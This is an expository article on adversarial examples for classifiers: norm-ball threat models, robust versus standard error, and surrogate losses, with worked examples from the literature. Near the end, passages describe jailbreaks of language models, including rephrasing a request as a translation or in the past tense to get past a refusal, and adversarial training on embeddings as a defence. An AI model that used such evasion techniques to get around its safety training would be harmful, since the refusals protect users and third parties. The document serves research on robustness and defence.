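# The robust 0-1 loss under norm-bounded perturbations, and the logistic loss that stands in for it

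## What is an adversarial perturbation, and how is a classifier's error measured?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, such as sorting emails into spam and legitimate mail. In machine learning, a training procedure adjusts the program's internal numbers, called parameters, until the program classifies a large collection of labelled examples well. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen so that the trained classifier gets the changed input wrong. The changed input is called an adversarial example.

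The best-known example comes from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*. They took a photograph that GoogLeNet, a neural network for recognising objects, correctly labelled "panda". For every number in the encoded image, they computed whether raising or lowering it would make the network's answer worse, then moved it by 0.007 in that direction. This change matches the smallest bit of an ordinary 8-bit image, and the two pictures look the same to a human viewer. *Convolutional neural networks*, an overview for radiologists that reprints the pictures, reports that the network's confidence was 57.7% for "panda" before the change and 99.3% for "gibbon" after it.

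### The first attacks

Two groups published attacks of this kind in 2013. In *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, first published that year and put online in 2017, Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017) mainly targeted software that detects malicious PDF files by counting keywords in the file's structure. An attacker cannot easily delete a keyword without corrupting the file, but can add as many as needed. Adding 5 to 10 keywords was almost always enough to evade a linear support vector machine, which uses a weighted sum of the keyword counts, when the alarm threshold was set so that 0.5% of harmless files triggered it. The group also altered an image of a handwritten "3" until a classifier took it for a "7". When the search also rewarded resemblance to known examples of a "7", the result looked like a blend of the two digits. Without that reward, the altered image resembled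 a "7" only weakly, but the classifier still got it wrong.

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (December 2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues reported the weakness in deep networks for image recognition and coined the term "adversarial examples". They started from photographs that the network AlexNet classified correctly and found, very close to each, an image that AlexNet labelled "ostrich". They chose the wrong label in advance and searched for the smallest change that produced it. Biggio and colleagues had instead fixed the largest permitted change and pushed the classifier's output as far towards the wrong side as it would go. Measurements of robust error follow Biggio and colleagues' approach.

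Random noise causes far fewer errors than adversarial perturbations, even when the noise is larger. On handwritten digits, Szegedy and colleagues reduced a small network's accuracy on its own training images to zero with changes whose root mean square was 0.058 per pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). Random noise about five times as large, with a standard deviation of 0.3, made the same network err on only 5% of the images. Inputs that fool the network are therefore close to nearly every image, but random noise rarely produces them, so a test with random noise is a poor guide to the worst case.

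Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, object to histories of the field that begin with deep networks. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, had already shown that changing a few words could get spam past a linear filter and leave the message readable. Work in 2013 added a search that follows the gradient (the direction in which the score changes fastest), which also works against non-linear classifiers. It also showed that networks with excellent test results fail under changes people can't see.

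### Score, margin and two ways to count a mistake

Each input x has a label y, which is either +1 or −1. A classifier computes a real number f(x), called the score, and predicts the score's sign. The product y·f(x), called the margin, is positive when the prediction is right and negative when it is wrong. The cautious convention is to count a score of zero as a mistake.

The 0-1 loss equals 1 if y·f(x) ≤ 0 and 0 otherwise. Its average over the data distribution is the standard error, the probability that the classifier mislabels a newly drawn input. In practice, we estimate it as the fraction of test inputs the classifier mislabels. Even the best possible classifier can have a nonzero standard error, because it predicts the most probable label for each input and errs whenever a less probable label occurs (Jamieson, 2018, lecture slides).

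A classifier with low standard error can still be extremely sensitive to small perturbations. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) gives an example with 2 × 2 images. Class +1 shows a vertical line and class −1 a horizontal one, with line pixels at 1 and background pixels at 0. The example then adds 0.05 to every pixel of the first class and subtracts 0.05 from every pixel of the second. The classifier predicts the sign of a score equal to half the sum of the pixels, minus 1. A vertical-line image sums to 2.2 and scores 0.1, while a horizontal-line image sums to 1.8 and scores −0.1, so every margin is 0.1 and the standard error is zero. But darkening each pixel of a vertical-line image by slightly more than 0.05 makes the score negative, even though the line is still vertical. The classifier responds to overall brightness and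 ignores the direction of the line. Conversely, a classifier that always answers +1 is unaffected by any perturbation but gets all of class −1 wrong.

The 0-1 loss records only which side of zero the margin falls on. The logistic loss also takes account of how far from zero it lies. It comes from reading the score as a statement of probability, in which the classifier assigns the true label the probability 1/(1 + e^(−m)) at margin m. The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability:

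logistic loss = ln(1 + e^(−m)).

| Margin m | Probability of the true label | 0-1 loss | Logistic loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.127 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1 | 0.693 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 1 | 2.127 |

The logistic loss shrinks towards zero as the margin grows but never reaches it, and when the margin is negative, the loss rises almost in proportion to the margin's size. Doubling every score changes no predictions and therefore no 0-1 losses, but it does change the logistic loss, which falls from 0.127 to 0.018 at the first margin in the table and rises from 2.127 to 4.018 at the last.

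With more than two classes, the network produces one score per class, and the softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their sum. Cross-entropy is the negative logarithm of the true class's probability. For two classes, this is exactly the logistic loss, with the difference between the two scores as f(x). In the panda example, the cross-entropy was −ln 0.577, or 0.55, before the perturbation. Afterwards, the probability of "gibbon" was 99.3%, which left at most about 0.7% for "panda", so the cross-entropy rose to at least 4.9, while the 0-1 loss rose from 0 to 1.

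### How large is a change?

To call a perturbation small one needs a measure of length, and the usual measures are the ℓp norms. Write the perturbation as a vector r, with one entry for each number in the input. The ℓ1 norm adds up the absolute values of the entries. The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squares. The ℓ∞ norm, or max norm, is the largest absolute value among the entries. All three belong to the family ‖r‖p = (Σ|rᵢ|^p)^(1/p), the last as the limit when p grows without bound. For r = (0.3, −0.4) they come to:

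- ℓ1: 0.3 + 0.4 = 0.7
- ℓ2: √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5
- ℓ∞: 0.4

The inputs within distance ε of the original form a perturbation ball of radius ε, whose shape depends on the norm. In two dimensions, the ℓ2 ball is a disc, the ℓ1 ball is a square standing on one corner, and the ℓ∞ ball is a square with sides of length 2ε parallel to the axes. In three dimensions, they are a solid sphere, an octahedron and a cube, respectively. At equal radius, the ℓ1 ball fits inside the ℓ2 ball, which fits inside the ℓ∞ ball. At ε = 0.45, the vector above is permitted under the ℓ∞ norm but not under the ℓ1 or ℓ2 norm.

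For images, an ℓ∞ limit stops any single pixel from changing by more than ε, while an ℓ2 limit restricts the Euclidean distance between the whole image and the original (Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues, 2018, lecture notes, *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*). The difference grows with the number of pixels. The handwritten digits in the early experiments have 784 pixels (28 × 28). Biggio and colleagues allowed a total grey-level change of 5,000 on a 255-step scale, which is an ℓ1 radius of about 19.6 when pixel values are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. That is enough to turn 19 pixels from black to white. Goodfellow and colleagues used an ℓ∞ radius of 0.25 on the same kind of image. Under that limit no pixel can go from black to white, but all 784 can change by a quarter of the full range at once, which adds up to an ℓ1 norm of 196. One of their networks misclassified 89.4%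 of the test digits after such a change. The average distortion of 0.058 in the experiment with random noise corresponds to an ℓ2 norm of roughly 1.6. A radius is therefore hard to interpret without its norm and the scale of the pixels.

### What the attacker may do

A norm and a radius limit how far an attacker can move an input. A threat model specifies what the attacker may change, by how much, and with what knowledge of the classifier. Biggio and Roli organise it by the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. The goal may be any wrong answer or one particular wrong answer. A white-box attacker knows everything about the system, including the trained parameters. A gray-box attacker typically knows the features and the type of classifier but has to train a substitute classifier to attack. A black-box attacker relies mostly on the system's answers to queries.

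Robust error, the share of inputs with at least one misclassified point in their ball, assumes an attacker at least as strong as a white-box one, because it counts a misclassified point whether or not any real attacker could find it. This is a fairly realistic assumption, since limited knowledge need not weaken an attack much. Biggio and colleagues repeated their PDF attack without access to the target's parameters or training data, using a substitute trained on only 100 files labelled by the target. Files built against the substitute evaded the target only slightly less often than those built with full knowledge.

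Whether an attack works can also depend on where the attacker can alter the input. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) points out that all earlier work had let the attacker feed data directly into the classifier. The panda example requires this access. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the perturbation changes the 32-bit numbers that the network reads but is too small to alter the picture's 8-bit version, so saving the image in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the perturbation.

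A poisoning attack puts harmful examples in the training data, which alters the classifier itself, including its behaviour on inputs the attacker never touches. An evasion attack, the kind that perturbation balls and robust error describe, leaves the trained classifier as it is and looks for a test input on which it already errs. Fawzi and colleagues restrict their analysis to a fixed classifier for this reason. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the taxonomy of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, treats evasion and poisoning as separate categories.

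Error under evasion attacks is measured in the worst case, so an input counts as a failure if any point in the ball around it is misclassified. Ordinary training instead minimises the average logistic loss or cross-entropy at the unperturbed training inputs. Mądry and colleagues argue that adversarial examples are unsurprising, since this objective takes no account of an attacker. Training on the worst point of each ball instead of its centre does account for one. Even then, the procedure looks for the point with the largest logistic loss and tries to lower that loss, whereas robust error depends only on whether the ball contains a misclassified point.

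## Why is the perturbation limited by a norm?

The broadest definition of an adversarial example covers any input that an attacker has designed so that the classifier's answer differs from the true label, however far it is from existing inputs. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) explain in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* that researchers rarely use this definition because applying it to a new input requires knowing the true label, which usually only a person can supply. Researchers therefore start from a test input that already has a label and let the attacker move it by at most ε in a chosen ℓp norm.

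### What a norm ball makes possible

If ε is small enough, every point of the ball should have the same true label as its centre. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) names this as the assumption behind the usual definition. Under this assumption, altered images don't need new labels. An attack that takes 10 steps on each of 50,000 training images produces 500,000 altered images in one pass through the data, and a program can check them all against the original labels.

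A better measure of similarity might preserve labels more reliably, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that a perfect one would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Under a perfect measure, any input would be closer to every input of its own class than to any input of another class. One could then classify new inputs without error by copying the label of the nearest labeled example. Norms are imperfect measures, but they can be computed without first solving the classification problem.

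A norm ball also gives every model the same test, because once researchers have chosen p and ε, the permitted inputs around each test image do not depend on the classifier. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a specification, a claim of robustness is either impossible or trivial to refute. Suppose the designers of a defence claim that it is robust to ℓ2 perturbations of norm up to 1.5. One misclassified point within that distance of a test image disproves the claim for that image. An adversarial example that changes each coordinate by at most 0.1 does not necessarily disprove it, because the ℓ2 norm of such a perturbation can be as large as 5.5 on an image with 3,072 numbers.

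Searching the ball also takes little computation. Attacks that follow the gradient move the input in small steps. If a step leaves the ball, the attack returns to the nearest permitted point, an operation called projection. For the ℓ∞ ball, this means clipping each coordinate separately. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) uses steps of 2/255 per colour value in training and a limit of 8/255. A value that has already moved by 7/255 would reach 9/255 after another step in the same direction, and projection returns it to 8/255. For the ℓ2 ball, projection shortens the whole perturbation to length ε if it is longer than that. Either operation takes far less time than running the network once, whereas a set such as "all photographs that still show a horse" has no comparable operation.

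The ball's simple shape also makes it possible to prove that some inputs are safe from attack. An ℓ∞ ball confines each coordinate to the interval from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε. Carrying these intervals through the network layer by layer gives a range that must contain the score at every point of the ball. If the whole range lies on the correct side of zero, no attack inside the ball can succeed. The range is usually wider than necessary, so this method fails to certify some safe inputs. An exact answer is much harder to get. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) point out in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* that computing robustness to ℓp perturbations is NP-hard in general, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

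For very small perturbations, a formula gives the worst case directly. Let g be the gradient of the loss at the input. The loss then changes by approximately ⟨g, r⟩, the sum of the products of matching entries of g and r, and *From Approximation to Emergence*, a 2026 text on the theory of deep learning, gives its largest value over the ball. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states the result as

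max ⟨g, r⟩ over ‖r‖p ≤ ε = ε‖g‖q, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

The ℓq norm is the dual of the ℓp norm. For the ℓ∞ ball, the right-hand side is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The attacker reaches this value by moving each coordinate by ε in the direction of the sign of its gradient entry, as Goodfellow and colleagues did with the panda image. For a linear classifier, the same calculation gives the exact change in the score at any radius.

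A low robust error means that the classifier's error stays low under every attack inside the ball, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Training against a list of known attacks gives no such protection. Gilmer and colleagues attribute the difference to who moves first. If the attacker commits to a fixed procedure, the defender can collect its results and learn to recognise them. An attacker who moves second can adapt the procedure to the finished classifier, and Carlini and Wagner defeated many detectors this way.

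The worst case matters even when there is no attacker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million such trials have slightly less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, whereas a search for the worst case might find it. But if the search gets stuck before it finds the worst case, the measured robust error can be lower than the true one.

### Choosing the norm and the radius

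The choice of p depends on what the inputs are and what the attacker can do to them. An ℓ∞ limit suits images if the attacker may adjust all the pixels slightly. For inputs made of yes-or-no features, Carlini and colleagues suggest ℓ0, which counts how many coordinates change and is not strictly a norm. Switching a single feature from 0 to 1 is the largest possible change in the ℓ∞ norm, so an ℓ∞ limit would either rule out every change or allow them all.

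The radius ε should be small enough that no allowed perturbation changes the true label of x. Tramèr and colleagues write ε*(x) for the size of the smallest perturbation that turns x into a recognisable member of another class, so ε should be less than ε*(x). But ε*(x) varies between inputs and depends on human judgement, so it can't be calculated from a formula. Researchers mostly use the same radii as earlier papers so that they can compare results.

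On MNIST, the dataset of handwritten digits used in the early experiments, a common ℓ∞ radius is 0.3, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. If the radius were 0.5, no classifier could exceed a robust accuracy of about 11%, the share of images that show the most common digit. Every pixel value lies within 0.5 of mid-grey, so the ball around every image would contain the same uniform grey image. A classifier can give that grey image only one label, which would be wrong for every digit of another class.

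CIFAR-10 is a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, including horses, ships and trucks. Each has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, which makes 3,072 coordinates. The usual limits are 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm, or eight steps on the 8-bit colour scale, and 0.5 in the ℓ2 norm. One can compare them through the inequality

‖r‖∞ ≤ ‖r‖2 ≤ √d · ‖r‖∞,

where d is the number of coordinates. Here √3,072 is about 55.4, so an ℓ∞ ball of radius 8/255 reaches an ℓ2 distance of 55.4 × 0.0314, or about 1.74, at its corners. That is roughly three and a half times the usual ℓ2 limit. Yet an attacker with the ℓ2 budget may spend all of it on one coordinate and move that coordinate by half of its range, which the ℓ∞ limit forbids.

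| | ℓ∞ ball, ε = 8/255 | ℓ2 ball, ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Largest change to one coordinate | 0.031 (8 steps) | 0.5 (half the range) |
| Largest equal change to all 3,072 coordinates | 0.031 (8 steps) | 0.009 (2.3 steps) |
| Coordinates that can move by 8 steps at once | 3,072 | 254 |
| Largest ℓ2 distance from the centre | 1.74 | 0.5 |

Neither ball contains the other. Theoretical work can often ignore this. For example, *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) proves its results for ℓ2 perturbations and extends them to ℓ1 and ℓ∞ by rescaling the radius by a factor of at most √d. But in an experiment on CIFAR-10, this factor can be up to 55, which is enough to turn a barely visible change into one that destroys the image.

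### Attackers who make large changes

Gilmer and colleagues object that hardly any real attacker has to stay inside a small ball. Someone who illegally streams a pay-per-view boxing match must keep the fight watchable, but viewers will put up with cropping or a wide border. A spammer has to deliver an advertisement and can draw the image from scratch, so there is no original to stay close to. A thief unlocking a stolen phone by face recognition can show it anything. The group looked for a real system whose attackers would need an altered input that nobody could distinguish from the original, and found no convincing case.

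"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" is especially critical of the field's favourite example, in which an attacker subtly alters a stop sign so that self-driving cars fail to recognise it. The attacker could instead put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning. Cars must cope with missing signs anyway. A classifier that resists tiny perturbations but recognises fewer unaltered signs could make the car less safe.

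Norms are also a poor measure of how visible a change is. Gilmer and colleagues note that shifting a picture by one pixel looks subtle to a viewer but is usually a large change in any ℓp norm. For example, moving a white vertical line, one pixel wide and 28 pixels high, sideways by one pixel on a black background changes 56 pixels by 1, the full range. The ℓ∞ distance is 1, the largest possible, and the ℓ2 distance is about 7.5.

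Carlini and colleagues accept that the ℓp threat model is "highly limited", but defend it as a minimum requirement because a classifier that fails against small perturbations will almost certainly fail against a realistic attacker, who has more options. This argument is convincing when the attacker can make any perturbation in the ball. For example, a pirate who can crop and re-encode a video can also change each pixel by 8/255. The argument is weaker for someone who puts stickers on a road sign, because they cannot set individual pixels in a car's camera, and for someone who modifies malware, because the program must still run after the change. In those cases, the ball may contain errors that no attacker can trigger.

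### When the true label changes inside the ball

Tramèr and colleagues challenged the assumption about labels directly by looking for small perturbations that change what a person sees but not the classifier's answer. For each of 100 MNIST test digits, they found the closest image of another class, after small rotations and shifts, and altered the digit towards it within the permitted radius. They also altered 50 digits by hand in an image editor that enforced the limit. Forty people then labelled a mixture of altered and unaltered digits. An alteration counted as successful if at least 70% of the people agreed on a new label.

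At an ℓ∞ radius of 0.3, the automatic method succeeded on 21% of the digits and the manual method on 26%. At 0.4, they succeeded on 37% and 88%. By contrast, all the evaluators gave the same label to 98 of 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% of them agreed on the other two.

Even a network with proven robustness can mislabel these images. In 2019, Zhang and colleagues published a network with a proof that, for at least 87% of the test digits, it keeps the correct original label under any perturbation of up to 0.4 per pixel. On the 100 automatically altered digits at that radius, the network gave the original label 96% of the time but agreed with the human evaluators on only 63%. On the digits altered by hand, agreement fell to 12%. The proof is correct, but it only guarantees that the network keeps the original label, which is no longer right for many of these images.

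Training for robustness made this failure more common. Tramèr and colleagues compared an ordinary network with one trained against ℓ∞ perturbations of size 0.3, using the successful alterations at that radius. The ordinary network's predictions matched the new human labels on 33% of these images, and the robust network's matched on none. The comparison used only about 20 images, but networks trained at increasing radii showed the same tendency.

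In natural photographs too, the norm of a change doesn't show whether the subject has changed. Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch in a photograph with a pineapple, a change with an ℓ2 norm of 19. They then added random noise of the same norm to the original, and the noise was imperceptible. A classifier whose output stays the same under every change of that size will give the pineapple image the same label as the goldfinch.

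Smaller radii can also make an image's original label invalid. Bartoldson and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 at the standard radius of 8/255. They attacked the network that was then the most robust on record and collected the 2,629 of the 10,000 test images that it got wrong after the attack. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 then tried to classify them. The team counted an image as valid if at least two of the four gave the original label, or if one person gave it with high confidence. By this rule, 727 images were invalid. In 39% of those, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, because the attack had in effect drawn an object of that class.

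The figure of 727 is a rough estimate, because the only human judges were three members of the team. It may also undercount the balls that contain a change of label, because the group examined only images that fooled the network. A ball can contain an image that has changed class for a person while the network still gives it the old label. Even so, with 727 cases out of 10,000, the assumption seems to hold for most CIFAR-10 images at this radius and to fail for a noticeable minority. For that minority, robust error penalises a classifier for agreeing with people. Bartoldson and colleagues propose removing such images from the test and designing attacks that keep images valid.

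A smaller radius reduces the number of mislabelled points, but training can still make a network insensitive to changes larger than the radius. Tramèr and colleagues found that networks trained at radius 0.2 were worse than an ordinary network at detecting when perturbations of size 0.3 or more had changed the actual digit. Adding small rotations and shifts to the training made the networks' labels match people's more often, though networks trained at large radii still did worse than the ordinary one.

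### Robustness in one norm and not in another

A classifier may resist ℓ∞ perturbations and fail against ℓ1 perturbations, or the reverse. Tramèr and Boneh (2019) prove in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* that for some data no classifier can resist both. In their example, the label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One strong feature x₀ equals y with a high probability p₀ and −y otherwise. The other d features are weak, and each is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is a constant divided by √d.

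Suppose d = 10,000 and η = 0.02. The sum of the weak features has a mean of 200y and a standard deviation of 100, so its sign gives the right label about 97.7% of the time. An ℓ∞ attacker with radius 2η = 0.04 can shift every weak feature and move the mean to −200y, which reduces the accuracy to 2.3%, but can change x₀ by only 0.04. An ℓ1 attacker with radius 2 can flip x₀ from +1 to −1 but can change the sum of the weak features by only 2.

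Combining the two kinds of feature does not make a classifier robust to both attackers. When the ℓ∞ attacker alters an input of class +1, the weak features have mean −η, while x₀ is still +1 with probability p₀. When the ℓ1 attacker flips x₀ in an input of class −1, the weak features also have mean −η, and x₀ is also +1 with probability p₀. The two altered inputs follow the same distribution, so whatever label the classifier gives is wrong for one of them. The same argument holds with the classes exchanged. The average of the two robust errors is therefore at least 1/2, which a classifier that always answers +1 also achieves.

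Researchers can define the permitted set as the union of several balls and train on the worst point in any of them. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) formulates this as a single optimisation problem and notes that the simple versions multiply the computation needed for training by the number of attacks. In Tramèr and Boneh's experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, networks trained against several kinds of perturbation usually had error rates 5 to 10 percentage points higher against each kind than networks trained against that kind alone.

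The result for ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞ together on MNIST was much worse. The network's accuracy dropped to 52% under attacks that do not use gradients. It had appeared to resist all three because training had produced misleading gradients instead of real resistance to the ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks.

Even a union leaves out some attacks, such as one that combines half of one budget with half of another. Tramèr and Boneh prove that for a linear classifier, such mixtures of two ℓp perturbations are no stronger than attacks from the union. But a mixture of ℓ∞ noise and a small rotation or shift can be stronger than either change alone.

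### How researchers regard the ball now

A norm ball is still the standard way to define the allowed perturbations. *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training* (2026), which proposes a new defence, limits the attacker to an ℓp ball and lists ℓ∞, ℓ2 and ℓ0 as the common choices. *From Approximation to Emergence* presents the norm and radius as part of the specification of robustness, but notes that its norms model human perception imperfectly.

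Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* for keeping the norm bound. They call robustness in an ℓp ball a "toy" problem, necessary for real security but not sufficient, and still largely unsolved after a decade. They value its precise definition, which lets researchers measure progress and discover when a defence has failed, and they recommend similarly narrow problems for the security of language models. Two of the four authors, Carlini and Tramèr, had also taken part in the human-labelling study on MNIST. The two positions are compatible only if the radius is too small for the true class to change within the ball. If the class does change, a classifier that keeps the original label throughout the ball is wrong, so robustness in that ball cannot be necessary for security.

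Rando and colleagues also explain why the ball does not transfer easily to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a language model to produce harmful text despite its safety training. The correct label for an image depends on what it shows. An attacker who replaces a cat with a dog has achieved nothing, so it makes sense to require that the altered picture stay close to the original. Harmful text is unacceptable whatever the prompt was, so a jailbreak attacker has no original to preserve and may write a role-play or hold a long conversation. Rando and colleagues say that people still find stronger attacks on language models than automatic searches do, while the opposite is true for image classifiers.

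### Balls around word embeddings

Researchers have nevertheless returned to the norm ball for training language models. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. Tokens are discrete, so an attack cannot follow the gradient through small changes of text. Embeddings can change gradually, so the methods for perturbing pixels work on them. He, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, credit Xhonneux and colleagues (2024) with training against perturbed embeddings. Also in 2024, two other groups, led by Sheshadri and by Casper, perturbed the hidden states, the vectors that the model computes in its inner layers.

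He and colleagues apply the second method to language models used as classifiers, for example in content moderation. They run the text through the model up to a chosen layer, search a ball of radius ε around the hidden states for the point with the highest loss, and train the model to give the right label both there and on the unaltered text. The attack may change the hidden states only at certain token positions, so the threat model includes those positions as well as ε. Training requires less computation than it would with a search over tokens, but the eight gradient steps per example still take about two-thirds of the total.

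A radius means something different for embeddings and hidden states than it does for pixels. A pixel radius describes images that an attacker could submit, but most points in an embedding ball correspond to no text, so a user who can only type cannot reach them. A small distance also doesn't guarantee the same meaning, since words with opposite meanings may have similar embeddings. The same ε is not equally strict for every model either. Many language models can be rewritten so that all their hidden vectors are twice as long and every output stays the same, and a given ε then permits only half as large a relative change. With hidden states, even the centre of the ball moves during training, because it depends on the parameters being trained.

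Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, perturb the embeddings of harmful prompts and train the model to refuse anyway. They regard a prompt as a trigger for harmful output, and its meaning need not survive the perturbation, so they don't need a small radius to keep a label correct. They set the radius to infinity to have one fewer setting to tune, and limit the attack only by its number of steps.

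Hu and colleagues argue that models trained in this way remain vulnerable because the training prompts cover too little of natural language. A model may refuse a request but comply when someone translates it or puts it in the past tense. To give the perturbations more starting points, they use a second language model to generate varied prompts that fit a given harmful answer, and they perturb the embeddings of those prompts too during training. They report considerably better resistance to several kinds of attack than earlier methods achieved with fixed sets of prompts.

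## How is the robust 0-1 loss defined, and what does it count?

Once a researcher has chosen a norm and a radius, the robust 0-1 loss of a classifier at an input x with label y is the largest 0-1 loss at any point x′ of the perturbation ball:

robust 0-1 loss = max 1[y·f(x′) ≤ 0] over ‖x′ − x‖p ≤ ε.

The term 1[y·f(x′) ≤ 0] is the ordinary 0-1 loss at x′, so a single misclassified point in the ball makes the maximum 1, even if the classifier gets every other point right. The robust loss is therefore 1 exactly when the worst-case margin, the smallest value of y·f(x′) in the ball, is zero or less. In *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*, Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) write the loss both as the maximum and as a condition on the worst-case margin, and treat the two as equal.

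Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, also count a score of zero as an error, even though they define it as a prediction of +1. An attacker therefore succeeds by lowering a positive example's score to exactly zero, although the predicted label is still correct.

The two forms can disagree when the margins in the ball approach zero without reaching it. Take the score f(x) = x, an input at 0.5 with label +1, and a radius of 0.5. If the ball excludes its endpoints, every margin in it is positive, so the maximum of the 0-1 loss is 0. But the infimum of the margins (the largest number that none of them falls below) is 0, so a test for "infimum ≤ 0" gives 1. If the ball includes its endpoints, it contains the point 0, where the margin is zero, and both forms give 1. The two forms agree whenever the ball is closed and the score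 is continuous, which is the usual case for neural networks, because the margin then reaches its infimum.

Five labelled points on a line show how the counting works. The classifier predicts the sign of f(x) = x, and the perturbation radius is 0.4.

| Input, label | Ball | Margin | Worst-case margin | 0-1 loss | Robust 0-1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2, − | −2.4 to −1.6 | 2 | 1.6 | 0 | 0 |
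| −0.3, − | −0.7 to 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.1, + | −0.3 to 0.5 | 0.1 | −0.3 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.8, + | 0.4 to 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −0.5, + | −0.9 to −0.1 | −0.5 | −0.9 | 1 | 1 |

The standard error is 1/5 and the robust error is 3/5. The classifier gets seven-eighths of the ball around −0.3 right and the whole ball around −0.5 wrong, but the robust 0-1 loss counts each as one error.

Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, write the robust error as the expected value of the largest loss in each neighbourhood. The maximum is taken before the average, so the attacker sees each input with its label and picks a separate perturbation for it. If the average were taken first, the attacker would have to apply the same shift to every input. In the example, a shift of +0.4 causes errors at −0.3 and −0.5, and a shift of −0.4 causes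 errors at 0.1 and −0.5. No single shift causes more than two errors, so this weaker attacker reaches an error rate of 2/5 instead of 3/5.

Some theoretical papers describe the attacker differently. The attacker may follow a fixed rule for each class, choose perturbations at random, or reshape the whole data distribution as long as no probability mass moves further than ε. Pydi and Jog (2022) show in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk* that each of these attackers can cause at least as much error as the one before it, and give conditions under which all of them produce the same robust error as the maximum over the ball.

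### Which label must the prediction match?

The formula above compares every prediction in the ball with the label of the original input. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, call this the corrupted-instance definition, because the classifier has to recover the original's label from a corrupted copy. They contrast it with the prediction-change definition, under which an attack succeeds if the classifier's prediction at x′ differs from its prediction at x, and the error-region definition, under which it succeeds if the prediction at x′ differs from the true label of x′ itself.

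The prediction-change definition needs no labels, but it ignores mistakes that stay the same throughout the ball. In the example, the classifier answers −1 everywhere around −0.5, where the label is +1. Because the prediction never changes, this definition misses the error and gives 2/5 instead of 3/5. A classifier that always answers +1 would score zero. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021) avoid this problem in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data* by counting an example if the classifier is wrong at x or changes its answer somewhere in the ball. This is equivalent to the robust 0-1 loss, since a classifier that is right at x and never changes its answer in the ball is right throughout it.

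Diochnos and colleagues prefer the error-region definition because it alone guarantees that a classifier with no mistakes has zero robust error. Suppose that inputs consist of two random bits, that the true answer is "yes" only for 11, and that the classifier has learned this rule exactly. An attacker who may flip one bit can change the classifier's answer on 11, 01 and 10, so its robust error is 3/4 if its predictions are compared with the original labels. But the true answer changes too in each of these cases, so the classifier is still correct on the altered inputs.

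Keeping the original label can also make a poor classifier look robust. Suppose the true answer is "yes" whenever three particular bits are 1, and the classifier requires those three and seventeen more. On inputs whose true answer is "no", an attacker must flip about ten bits on average to make the classifier say "yes". But the attacker needs at most four flips to reach an input where the true answer is "yes" and the classifier still says "no".

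Both examples depend on perturbations that change the true label. If the label is constant within every ball, the corrupted-instance and error-region definitions agree. They differ for balls like those on MNIST in which people saw a different digit. The error-region definition would handle such balls correctly if the perturbed inputs had labels. Because they usually don't, *Statistically Robust Neural Network Classification* (2019) uses the corrupted-instance definition, and benchmarks also measure robust accuracy against the original label.

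### Standard error plus boundary error

Every ball contains its own centre, so an input that the classifier already gets wrong always counts as a robust error. The remaining robust errors are inputs that the classifier gets right but that have a misclassified point within distance ε. Zhang and colleagues call the probability of such an input the boundary error. No input belongs to both groups, so the probabilities add up:

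robust error = standard error + boundary error.

In the example, this is 3/5 = 1/5 + 2/5. The boundary error comes from −0.3 and 0.1, which are on the correct side of the decision boundary at 0 but less than 0.4 away from it. A misclassified input near the boundary counts only in the standard error, so moving the misclassified point from −0.5 to −0.2 would leave all three figures the same.

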